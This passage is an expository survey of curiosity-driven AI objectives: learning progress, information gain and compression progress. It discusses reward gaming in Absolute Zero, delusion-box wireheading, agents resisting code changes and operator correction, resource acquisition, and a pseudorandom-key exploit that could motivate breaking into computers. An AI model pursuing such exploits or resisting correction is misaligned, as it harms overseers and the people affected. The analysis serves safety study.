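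Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model to invent its tasks as well as solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model first acts as proposer and writes a task, then acts as solver and tries to work out whichever of the three is missing. A Python interpreter checks the answers. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is:

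- 0, if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s, otherwise

The proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that it gets right four times. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for tasks the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. It also measures difficulty at a single moment, so it is only a proxy for learning progress and can still reward noise. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess among eight equally likely outputs. The proposer would earn about 0.53 on average, slightly more than for a task that the solver understands and gets right half the time. The proposer would keep earning this because the solver would never improve.

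Zhao and colleagues used hand-written rules to keep out the most obvious noise. They rejected programs that gave different outputs when run twice, and banned 15 Python modules, including those for random numbers and for hashing, a standard way to scramble data. A proposer could still write its own scrambling function.

The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. But the proposer's reward contributed little. The general-purpose model of the same size improved from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and to 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver. About four-fifths of this gain therefore came from practising on checkable tasks that the model wrote without being rewarded for writing them well.

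The reward also seems to favour obscure code. Zhao and colleagues found that the proposer often wrote more convoluted programs than the solver needed for the same function. While proposing a task, a version based on Meta's Llama model set out to write a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. This output is weak evidence of a wish to harm anyone, since the instructions asked for a difficult IQ test and the model was rewarded for stumping the solver. The reward itself is worrying because it encourages a model to write programs whose behaviour is hard to predict.

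*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent work with mixed results. WorldLLM (2025) keeps plain-language theories about how its environment behaves, and it looks for experiences that test them. It did better when it sought prediction errors than when it sought learning progress, because progress was hard to estimate. In 2026, Eric Elmoznino and colleagues trained an agent to maximize the learning progress of a second model, which predicts better as it reads more observations even though its weights stay fixed. This worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment.

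### When a language model is curious

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most language-model agents are not curious at all. Such agents produce varied ideas and try many of them, but they draw every idea from a model that stays the same whatever happens. Some systems even give a "curiosity" bonus for unusual wording in the model's own output, which reveals nothing about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it meets four commitments, and add a fifth for open-ended work:

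1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context window, the text it can read at one time.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

One example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples hypotheses generates a variety of them, tests them in no particular order, and records the failures. A curious agent keeps a set of competing hypotheses and works out what each one predicts for every possible experiment. If one hypothesis predicts that the material will soften at 200 degrees and another predicts that it won't, heating it to that temperature is more informative than an experiment for which both predict the same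 result. The agent runs the most informative experiment, revises its hypotheses, and uses them to choose the next experiment.

People can check these commitments without looking inside the system. To check the second, they can compare the agent's errors on new cases with those of an identical agent that received no observations. To check the fourth, they can clear the agent's context and see whether its predictions stay accurate, then also erase its long-term store and see whether the accuracy disappears. Amayuelas and colleagues think WorldLLM meets the first four commitments, but found no system that fully meets all five.

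These are requirements for curiosity, not safety. An agent that meets the fourth might have a reason to protect its store from erasure if it also plans to maximize its progress over a long period. An agent that meets the fifth can choose topics that nobody wants it to study.

### Is the result design?

Learning progress rewards a system for reducing its prediction error, however it does so. The system can therefore improve its predictions without understanding anything it could explain to a person, which leaves a gap in the safety case. The four tests for telling design from search show how large this gap is.

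Oudeyer and colleagues' robot does poorly on the account test. Its predictors find the most similar stored experiences, so its errors can fall just because it has stored more of them. The regions might have served as a rough map of its activities, but Oudeyer and colleagues say their splitting rule produces many regions that people cannot easily interpret. The agent studying the new material does better if it writes its hypotheses in plain language, as WorldLLM does, but Amayuelas and colleagues would also accept predictions stored in a network's weights.

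*Absolute Zero* reports two experiments relevant to explanation and reuse. In the first, Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from the proposer's programs to make the tasks harder, and the model's performance dropped significantly. They think the comments had given the solver hints without which some tasks were impossible. Explanations thus helped the system even though it was not rewarded for writing them. In the second, the proposer had to build new programs out of earlier ones. It often just returned an earlier program's output unchanged, which met the requirement without building anything, and the researchers saw no significant benefit. Rewarding learning progress would have discouraged this shortcut only if the model also had nothing left to learn from the resulting task.

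The curious materials agent does better on the failure test than the one that merely samples. When an experiment goes wrong, the curious agent updates its beliefs about the material, much as Flint revised his view of code 403, while the other agent only records another failed attempt.

MAGELLAN only appears to pass the prediction test. It predicts whether the agent will succeed, and for simple goals it is nearly always right, but it bases the prediction on how the agent has done on similar goals, not on an explanation of how the agent will reach this one. A person who wanted to know why the agent expected to grow a lion would learn only that it had recently succeeded at something similar.

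## Information gain

The curious materials agent picks experiments for which its hypotheses predict different results. Information gain quantifies that preference. To use it, a system needs an explicit set of hypotheses with a probability for each.

### Measuring a change of belief

Write w(h) for the probability of hypothesis h before an observation o, and w(h | o) for its probability afterwards. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, summed over all hypotheses:

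IG(o) = Σ w(h | o) log₂ [w(h | o) / w(h)]

Information gain is measured in bits. It is zero if an observation leaves the system's beliefs unchanged, and it is never negative. Before an experiment, the system does not know the outcome, so it averages the gain over every possible outcome, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This average is the expected information gain, and the system can use it to rank experiments.

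Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely: a new material softens at 200 degrees, or it does not. Heating the material to 200 degrees shows which is true. The probability of the true hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 1 and that of the other falls to 0, so the information gain is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit in either case. The result of a fair coin toss is just as uncertain, but both hypotheses give heads a probability of 1/2, so the toss does not change their probabilities and the gain is 0 bits.

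| Experiment | Uncertainty about the result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, with a reliable instrument | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Heating, with an instrument that is wrong 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Tossing a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The expected gain is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew which hypothesis was true. For the coin these are equal, so the expected gain is zero. An agent that calculates information gain correctly ignores the noisy TV for the same reason.

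The score is only as reliable as the beliefs used to calculate it. A system that is 99% sure the material will not soften expects to gain just 0.08 bits from heating it, although the unexpected result would provide 6.6 bits. An overconfident system will therefore skip tests that would have corrected it. Finding the best sequence of experiments also takes a lot of computation, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber note grows exponentially with the number of steps considered.

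### Knowledge-seeking agents

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau studied idealized agents whose only goal is to gain knowledge. They are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to work out what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two versions of Orseau's agent. The original seeks entropy, which means observations it considers improbable, while a version he published with colleagues in 2013 seeks expected information gain. They behave identically in a deterministic world, because an improbable observation there always rules out many hypotheses, but they behave differently when events are partly random. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, put a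 tile that emitted random signals next to the starting point in a grid world. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what such agents would do if they could falsify their own inputs. In its model, everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box". The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent sends it a program that transforms the incoming observation.

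A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward forever. Even if the agent is unsure that the box exists, Ring and Orseau calculate that it will start using the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. Here r̄ is the average reward the agent expects without the box, so an average of 0.5 gives a threshold of two-thirds. An agent with a fixed goal uses the box to show itself the goal achieved, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions uses it to show itself something predictable.

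A knowledge-seeking agent does not benefit from the box in this way. If it programs the box to report that the material softened, it will see that report whichever hypothesis is true, so it learns as little from the report as from the coin toss. The box also hides the real result, which would have been informative.

Ring and Orseau argue this informally, without a proof, and the argument depends on several assumptions. It concerns an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and concludes only that this agent will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. The agent must also remember what it set the box to show, or it might mistake its own fabricated observations for new information.

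Two further assumptions would be hard to guarantee in a real machine. The first is that the box can change what the agent observes but not how the score is calculated. In a working system the score is a stored number, and an agent trained to maximize that number has the same reason to overwrite it as a reward-seeker has to use the box. The second is that the agent's beliefs change only through evidence. A system that could erase its record of the heating test and run the test again would gain a second bit for learning the same fact. With learning progress, the negative reward for rising errors cancels such a gain, but information gain is never negative, so nothing in the score would cancel it.

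Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box already supplies maximum reward, so the only threat to that reward is losing the code that operates the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive and to prevent changes to its code, since a modified agent might no longer choose informative actions. But survival is not its only aim, because it gains no information just by staying intact.

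Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their result favours information gain over reward on the problem of a corrupted score, but is much less reassuring on other problems that matter for safety. An agent that resists changes to its code would also resist an operator who wanted to correct it.

### Why thorough exploration is fatal

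An agent with every reason to survive may still get itself killed, because it has to find out what is lethal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this is close to inevitable for a large class of reward-seeking agents.

Their theorem concerns agents that are guaranteed to learn to act well in any computable environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. An agent stuck in a trap therefore meets this standard as long as it could do no better from inside the trap.

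The theorem also assumes "no heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under its assumptions, for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation in which a fixed plan would cause it with at least some minimum probability ε. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing a great deal of other power.

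The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything. Suppose that it has carried out some plan n times and never does so again. There is another computable environment that looks exactly the same so far, but in which carrying out the plan once more brings maximal reward for ever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and it cannot tell the two apart without trying the plan again. It therefore tries every computable plan infinitely often.
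2. Some of those plans are dangerous. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero. With a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is below 0.005%.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

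E can be any event, so the theorem covers harm to other people as well as to the agent. If an asymptotically optimal agent keeps having the chance to burn down the laboratory, it will eventually either do so or lose the opportunity. The theorem sets no time limit, however, and it does not apply to agents that are not asymptotically optimal. AIXI is one such agent, because it may decide that more exploration is not worth the risk.

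The result bears on information gain because two of the known asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and Inq, use it to explore. However, they explore to earn reward later, and the theorem does not cover agents that seek only information. Its proof relies on a hypothetical environment that gives maximal reward forever, but an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite cannot keep gaining information forever. Whether an agent that seeks only information avoids fatal experiments depends on how much it already knows and how far ahead it plans.

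Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Mentee calculates how much information it expects to gain by handing over control for a while, and the more it expects to gain, the more likely it is to do so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. The mentor does not have to be an expert but must not cause a disaster.

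### Harmful experiments and access to instruments

The formula for information gain has no term for harm. Suppose a system thinks there is a 50% chance that a chemical is poisonous to people. Exposing a volunteer would settle the question and yield 1 bit of information, while a test on cells that is right 90% of the time would yield 0.53 bits. A system that ranked the experiments by information gain alone would choose to expose the volunteer. Dividing the gain by the cost of the experiment helps only if someone has included the risk of the volunteer's death in that figure.

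A system's incentive to keep instruments, data and computing power depends on how much it has left to learn. A system that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect to gain more information, in total, than its initial uncertainty. For the heating question that is 1 bit, and once the system has gained it, the furnace has nothing more to teach it. A system that is curious about everything has far more to gain and could have reason to keep laboratories and telescopes for a very long time. The incentive also depends on the planning horizon. Ring and Orseau's agent maximizes its knowledge at a distant future moment, so it would have good reason to spend its early steps securing equipment, even if it learned little meanwhile. Posing narrow questions with short deadlines weakens this incentive without changing the formula.

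### Scientist AI

Another approach is to calculate information gain in a system that never acts on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions but pursues no goals. One component generates theories, and another uses all the plausible theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

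In their plan for research, the system keeps a probability distribution over theories and suggests experiments, favouring those with a higher expected information gain. People then carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results are added to the data. A neural network learns from imaginary cases to estimate the gain. For each case, the system draws a candidate experiment, a plausible theory, and an outcome that the theory predicts, then compares the outcome's probability under that theory with its overall probability. In the heating example, these probabilities are 1 and 1/2, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1 bit. For the coin toss, both are 1/2, so the logarithm is 0.

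Because the score does not account for harm, a copy of the Scientist AI acts as a guardrail, screening out dangerous or unethical experiments. Bengio and colleagues also recognize that a system choosing experiments might plan to tamper with its sources of information. They propose asking each question about a hypothetical world in which the AI's own computations lie outside the experiment and cannot be altered.

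A system that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. One proposal for giving a predictor no reason to influence anything is to train it on a fixed dataset, so that it can improve its score only by changing its own parameters. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a requirement called consequence invariance, which means that training must never select a predictor for what its answers bring about once people use them. Manipulating the collection of future data then does not improve the predictor's score in the current round of training. Observations made after deployment can enter only a later round, as ordinary records.

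The 2026 paper proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than a set amount of risk even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible untrained predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The difficulty is showing that both numbers are small. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors. It also says that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small, but could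 not establish it on their own.

The proof covers only the predictor. Choosing experiments partly reopens the feedback loop that the fixed dataset closes, because the experiments selected in one round determine the data for the next. A biased selection could therefore steer what later predictors learn. The 2026 paper assumes that the data are collected neutrally and leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work. Human experimenters and the guardrail reduce this risk, but they have to detect a bias that may be spread across many reasonable-looking suggestions.

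Scientist AI is also meant to produce theories that people can read, which would bring it closer to design than a system that only predicts well. This readability comes from a preference for compact causal theories and the requirement to state them in language. Information gain does not provide it, because it would reward a change in an opaque network's beliefs just as much. According to the 2025 proposal, however, some of the system's quick predictions will probably be hard to interpret fully.

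LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is still building the system. One essential step converts raw text into records of who claimed what. The 2026 paper specifies what this step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and test the core components at scale, and in September it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that agentic extensions are also in progress, but that the safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

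## Compressibility and compression progress

Bengio and colleagues count on compact theories to make their Scientist AI readable. That preference draws on an old idea that understanding something is in many respects the same as compressing it. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) traces this idea to Leibniz. For example, a person who sees the pattern in a table of numbers can write down the pattern and throw most of the table away.

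### Description length

The description length of some data is the number of bits it takes to write down a model, plus the number it takes to write down the data for a reader who already has the model:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits alternates between 0 and 1, except that ten of the bits are wrong. Copying it out takes 1,000 bits. A program that prints alternating bits might take 40, and listing the positions of the ten wrong bits takes about 100 more, for a total of about 140. If the program included those positions, it would print the string perfectly, but it would be about 100 bits longer, so the total would still be about 140.

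Memorizing therefore gains nothing when both parts count. The essay *Hutter Prize* describes a contest with this rule, in which entrants compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia and the size of the decompression program is added to that of the compressed file. According to the essay, the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

The better a system predicts events, the fewer bits it needs to describe them. It can encode an event in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave the event beforehand. If it is 99.9% sure that the sun will rise, encoding a sunrise takes about 0.001 bits, while encoding a morning without one would take about 10. For neural networks, Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a practical estimate of the total description length. They encode the training examples one at a time, using the network as it stands at that step, and the total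 number of bits is the area under the training-loss curve.

The lower limit on compressed length is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, the length of the shortest program that outputs them. No general method can find that program, so a system can only compare the compressors it has built.

### Dark rooms and white noise

A system that used description length as its criterion, preferring whatever takes the fewest bits to describe, would seek monotony. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an agent with a camera that always stays in the dark. Its record of black frames compresses to almost nothing, and it soon has nothing left to learn. If the agent instead faced a screen of white noise, its record could never be compressed.

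Schmidhuber proposes rewarding the change in compressibility. He defines an observation's subjective beauty as its compressibility for a particular observer at a particular time, and its interestingness as the rate at which that beauty grows. An observer who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode each new face by how it deviates from the prototype, so a face close to the prototype is beautiful in this sense. It is interesting only while the observer is still learning to compress it better. The dark room and the white noise earn no reward because the observer's compression of them doesn't improve.

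Write h for everything the agent has recorded, and C(p, h) for the description length of that record with compressor p. After a round of learning, the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both compressors have to compress the same record. Otherwise the agent could earn a reward just by turning from a leaf in the wind to a white wall, as Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot did.

This takes a lot of computation, because the agent keeps its entire history and has to run both compressors over all of it. Schmidhuber lets the measurement run alongside the process that chooses actions, so a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. He doesn't expect storage to be an obstacle, since he estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second.

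If the reward is negative whenever compression gets worse, most of the terms cancel over the agent's life, much as they do for learning progress. What remains is

total reward = bits the data cost on arrival − bits the same data cost at the end

The agent does best with observations that add a lot to its description of the data when they arrive, before it has learned from them, but add little later. Records of falling objects are like this for someone about to discover the law of gravity, but so are some data that have no value.

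Schmidhuber's agent maximizes expected reward over the rest of its life, and he points out that the formula implicitly covers the possibility of extending that life. So an agent that still has discoveries to make has a reason to survive, and one whose memory is nearly full has a reason to acquire more memory. He deliberately sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

### Predicting the next breakthrough

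A system can measure compression progress, like learning progress, only after it has done the learning. Training on everything to find out what is worth studying would take too many resources, and models that train indiscriminately on their own output tend to deteriorate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past breakthroughs on some data can predict further ones.

When a system adds new data to what it already has, the new data may be random, so the description of the data gets no shorter. They may contain a pattern of their own. Or they may share a pattern with the older data, so that the system can describe both more briefly than before. For example, a table of the Moon's positions could share a pattern with records of falling apples, since one law of gravity covers both.

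Let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the data x within r steps. When r is very small, the shortest program just contains the data and prints them. For the first million digits of π, that takes about 3.3 million bits. When r is large enough, a short program can calculate the digits instead, and Kʳ(x) drops to a tiny fraction of that length. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat each such drop as a breakthrough.

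Their main result concerns how recent the last one was. Imagine a system that tries more and more complex models. Let k be the best description length so far, m the complexity in bits of the model behind the last breakthrough, and t the complexity that the search has now reached. The chance of any further breakthrough is roughly

2^−(t − m)

up to a factor that depends on the length of the data. Each additional bit without a breakthrough halves the chance, and ten bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

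The proof works by counting strings. About 2^(k − m) strings share a history that ends at k and has its last breakthrough at m, because the other k − m bits are noise and can take any value. A future breakthrough would need a model of at least t bits, which leaves fewer than k − t bits for noise. Far fewer strings therefore have such a future. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with practical systems such as MAGELLAN, which rank goals by the size of recent progress.

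The forecast also depends on the prior, the probability that the system gives to every possible string before it observes anything. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors. The length prior treats the data as typed at random, so a string's probability depends only on its length. The algorithmic prior treats the data as the output of a randomly typed program, so strings that short programs can produce are more probable. The speed prior also penalizes long running times.

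Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits and the search has reached models of 200 bits. Under the length prior, a further breakthrough would save about 2 bits on average. Under the algorithmic prior, it would save about 400 bits and be about 800 times as likely. Under the speed prior, the system should expect almost no further improvement, assuming that any faster way to compress the data would already have turned up. How long a system should persist with a hard problem therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the world that it may be unable to check.

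The mathematics has an awkward feature. It measures time with the busy beaver function, the longest that any program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any computable one, so most of the running times in the theorems are physically impossible. To see whether the pattern survives at realistic scales, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, each for at most 100,000 steps:

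| System | How it computes | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of cells, each from its own state and its two neighbours' | about 34 million |
| BF | Runs a programming language with very few instructions | about 2.3 billion |

Many programs produced the same output at different speeds, so each output had a real curve of program length against running time. In all three systems, less progress remained the longer it had been since the last breakthrough, and more remained under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

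This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on impossible running times, but the programs were tiny and unrelated to real problems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the weather and living things are different, because each discovery there raises new puzzles. In such cases, a long record of progress may be a better guide than the date of the last success.

### A million bits from one key

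A system that prefers sources of recent breakthroughs will favour any source that supplies them on schedule, and such a source is easy to build. Looks credits the idea to Steve Rayhawk. It needs a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long sequence that no feasible test can tell from pure chance. An agent could use one as follows:

1. The agent builds a device that chooses a random 256-bit key and keeps it hidden.
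2. The device stretches the key into a million bits, which the agent records. The agent finds no pattern, so they add a million bits to its description length.
3. The device reveals the key. The agent already knows how the generator works, so it can now replace the whole sequence with the 256-bit key and a short reference to the generator.
4. The agent collects almost 999,744 bits of compression progress, and the device chooses another key.

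Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection after Schmidhuber presented compression as a goal for AI at an early Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Schmidhuber had thought of science and art as ways to raise the score. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk, Yudkowsky recalls suggesting another way, in which a machine encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. He argues that people looking for the maximum of a formula tend to skip options they find ridiculous, while an AI searches those too.

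Information gain resists this trick better. If an ideal reasoner knows the generator, it is uncertain only about the key, so it can expect to gain at most 256 bits from the whole episode. Compression progress rewards the gap between what the agent could work out in principle and what it can work out in practice, and cryptographers have made that gap very large. The same gap undermines Herrmann and Schmidhuber's assumption that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to the shortest description available in a given time. A program that contains the key is short and fast, but no feasible search would find it.

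The agent doesn't need to tamper with its score, because it really is learning, as the formula defines learning. But it needs hardware, since a faster generator supplies more bits and a larger memory holds more of them. An agent that planned far ahead would therefore have a reason to acquire both without limit.

### Possible repairs

Looks considers ignoring running time. The agent could then describe the sequence before it sees the key, with a program that tries every key until one reproduces the first few hundred bits. That program is hardly longer than the key itself, so the agent would gain almost nothing when the key was revealed. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so the agent would have to give itself credit for a program it could never run, and compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power.

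An alternative measure in Schmidhuber's paper adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so halving the time lowers the total by one bit. Trying every 256-bit key then adds about 256 bits, and revealing the key to the million-bit sequence would earn a reward of roughly 250 bits. This is much better than a million, but it depends on the same impossible program.

Looks prefers to weight the data by importance, giving no weight to pseudorandom sequences and some to books or images of faces. He argues that people don't value compression for its own sake, and that even music and mathematics matter to them because these connect with bodily experience. The weights would probably stop this exploit. But the criterion would no longer come from the system alone, since somebody would have to decide what is worth compressing, and the agent could also exploit a mistake in the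 weights.

Another repair would discount data that the agent made itself. The device would then bring no reward, but neither would many worthwhile activities. An agent that heats a new material to see whether it softens also makes its own data, as does a mathematician who calculates examples to look for a pattern. A strict discount would also rule out the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that a computer draws from a short formula, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber name as a source of seemingly endless regularities.

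The discount would also not cover data that other people encrypt. An agent could record internet traffic, which looks random, and then gain reward from every key it obtained. The discount would replace a harmless waste of electricity with a reason to break into computers. MIRI's transcript describes this general pattern as the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a capable system responds to each patch by finding the closest alternative that the patch does not forbid.

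The agent could instead receive a reward only for ideas that compress data from several independent sources. This rule would reward finding the law of gravity but not a key that decrypts only one sequence. An agent could still cheat by encrypting several streams with the same key and disguising their common origin, so the rule needs a reliable test of independence. But it rewards reuse, which engineers also look for when they divide an artifact into parts.

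### Turning repeated code into functions

Library learning applies description length to programs. A system looks for code it has written repeatedly and turns it into a function it can call by name. Suppose a 60-bit piece of code appears in ten programs, taking 600 bits in total. Defining a function might take 65 bits and each call 8 bits, which reduces the total to 145 bits. If the code appeared only once, the definition and call would take 73 bits instead of 60, so it would be better not to create the function.

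*DreamCoder* (2020), by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, describes a system that does this in cycles. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In one of its two "sleep" phases, it looks for structure that those programs share and adds it to its programming language as new functions, which can build on earlier ones. In the other, it generates "fantasy" programs in the enlarged language and trains a neural network on them to predict which functions a new task is likely to need. The researchers applied the system to eight kinds of task, and it rediscovered physical laws including Newton's and Coulomb's.

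This is the closest mechanical counterpart to Flint's factorization, since it divides programs into named, reusable parts. It can also make search much faster. In *Towards Heuristic Algorithmic Memory*, Özkural (2011) gave a program six small problems in a fixed order and let it reuse earlier solutions stored in memory. The search took 245 seconds, compared with 7,150 without the memory. Finding a function for the fourth power of a number took about 6 seconds instead of 1,759, because the program had already learned to square a number and only had to do so twice. Anyone who knows what squaring is can follow that solution. The memory grew by only 1,293 bytes. However, the problems were very simple, and their order made reuse easy.

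Systems built on large language models have had much less success. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems meant to build mathematical libraries, both with reported gains in accuracy. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas, small results that can help prove larger ones, and checks them with the proof assistant Isabelle. TroVE collects Python functions for solving word problems.

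LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to its final proofs, and of those, one occurred word for word in two solutions and none in three. Even when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted lemmas that kept only their names, they found six cases of reuse. After 3,201 test questions, TroVE had 15 functions in its libraries. It reused two of them in correct answers, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

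The lemmas might still have helped indirectly, for example by giving the model something to imitate. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore gave LEGO-Prover a separate memory for each problem, so that nothing could carry over between problems. On 12 problems, with 50 attempts at each, this version solved only one fewer than the original. They also tested TroVE without its library, still allowing 15 attempts per question. It did better than the original in three of the four subjects, and significantly better in two. They suspect that LEGO-Prover gained mainly from retrying failed lemmas, and TroVE from taking a majority vote among its answers.

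These experiments were small and used GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, both far weaker than the models of 2026. The test questions may also have offered little to reuse, since standard Python libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common. The same researchers returned to LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) and again found strong reasons for scepticism. They ask developers to check whether a system actually uses its library, and to compare it with systems given the same amount of computing power.

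The contrast with DreamCoder suggests that a library should be penalized for its size. Under a description-length score, a lemma that appears in only one proof adds more length than it removes, so nearly all the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's final proofs would have failed the test. Accuracy alone did not reveal the problem, because the model could solve a question from first principles and the unused library did not lower its score.

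### Short descriptions and human readers

A description can be very short and still be hard for people to understand. Schmidhuber's example is a drawing that includes a vase with a flower. A simple procedure generates the drawing from a pattern of circles. Most viewers quickly notice that the curves fit together somehow, but few can immediately state the rule. He reports that people who understand the rule tend to like the drawing more. This is an informal observation, and he leaves controlled experiments on human curiosity to others.

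Rule 110 is a more extreme case. The complete rule fits into 8 bits, one for each possible state of a cell and its two neighbours. But it can carry out any computation, so even someone who knows the rule has no general shortcut for predicting what it will do.

Compression can also remove what readers need. Web developers often shrink their code before publishing it by deleting comments and replacing descriptive names with single letters. The program runs the same way but is much harder to follow. Comments take up bits, and they save none unless they help the system predict or build something else. Minimizing description length therefore rewards dividing work into reusable parts, but not explaining them. Flint measured a story's length in concepts that its reader already has, whereas a compressor counts bits in its own language.

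But Schmidhuber's definition doesn't require the observer to be the machine. Engineers could try to reward a system for how much it shortens the descriptions that people need, using a model of what those people already know. This would encourage the system to explain its work in familiar terms. But the reward would still be the difference between the description length when the data arrive and the length at the end, so the system could also earn it by confusing people first and clearing up the confusion later.

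## Interestingness and novelty

Compression progress can reward a revealed key as much as a law of physics because the formula measures only bits, though few people would find the key interesting. Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to give machines some of this human judgement of what is interesting, first by writing rules, later by rewarding novelty, and recently by asking language models.

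### Worth scores in AM and Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, in 1976 to explore elementary set theory and number theory. Some of its 243 hand-written heuristics rated how interesting a concept was, using criteria such as how many examples it had or whether it was linked to other highly rated concepts. AM used these ratings to choose what to explore next. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that AM rediscovered the prime numbers this way.

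Lenat later decided that AM owed much of its success to its programming language, Lisp. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by editing the code. For instance, it could generalize "set of sets" by replacing "set" with "list" in the definition. Such edits often produced sensible mathematics because common mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp. They worked much less often once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page. A program can therefore find many interesting things because they are common in the space it searches, however good or bad its ratings are.

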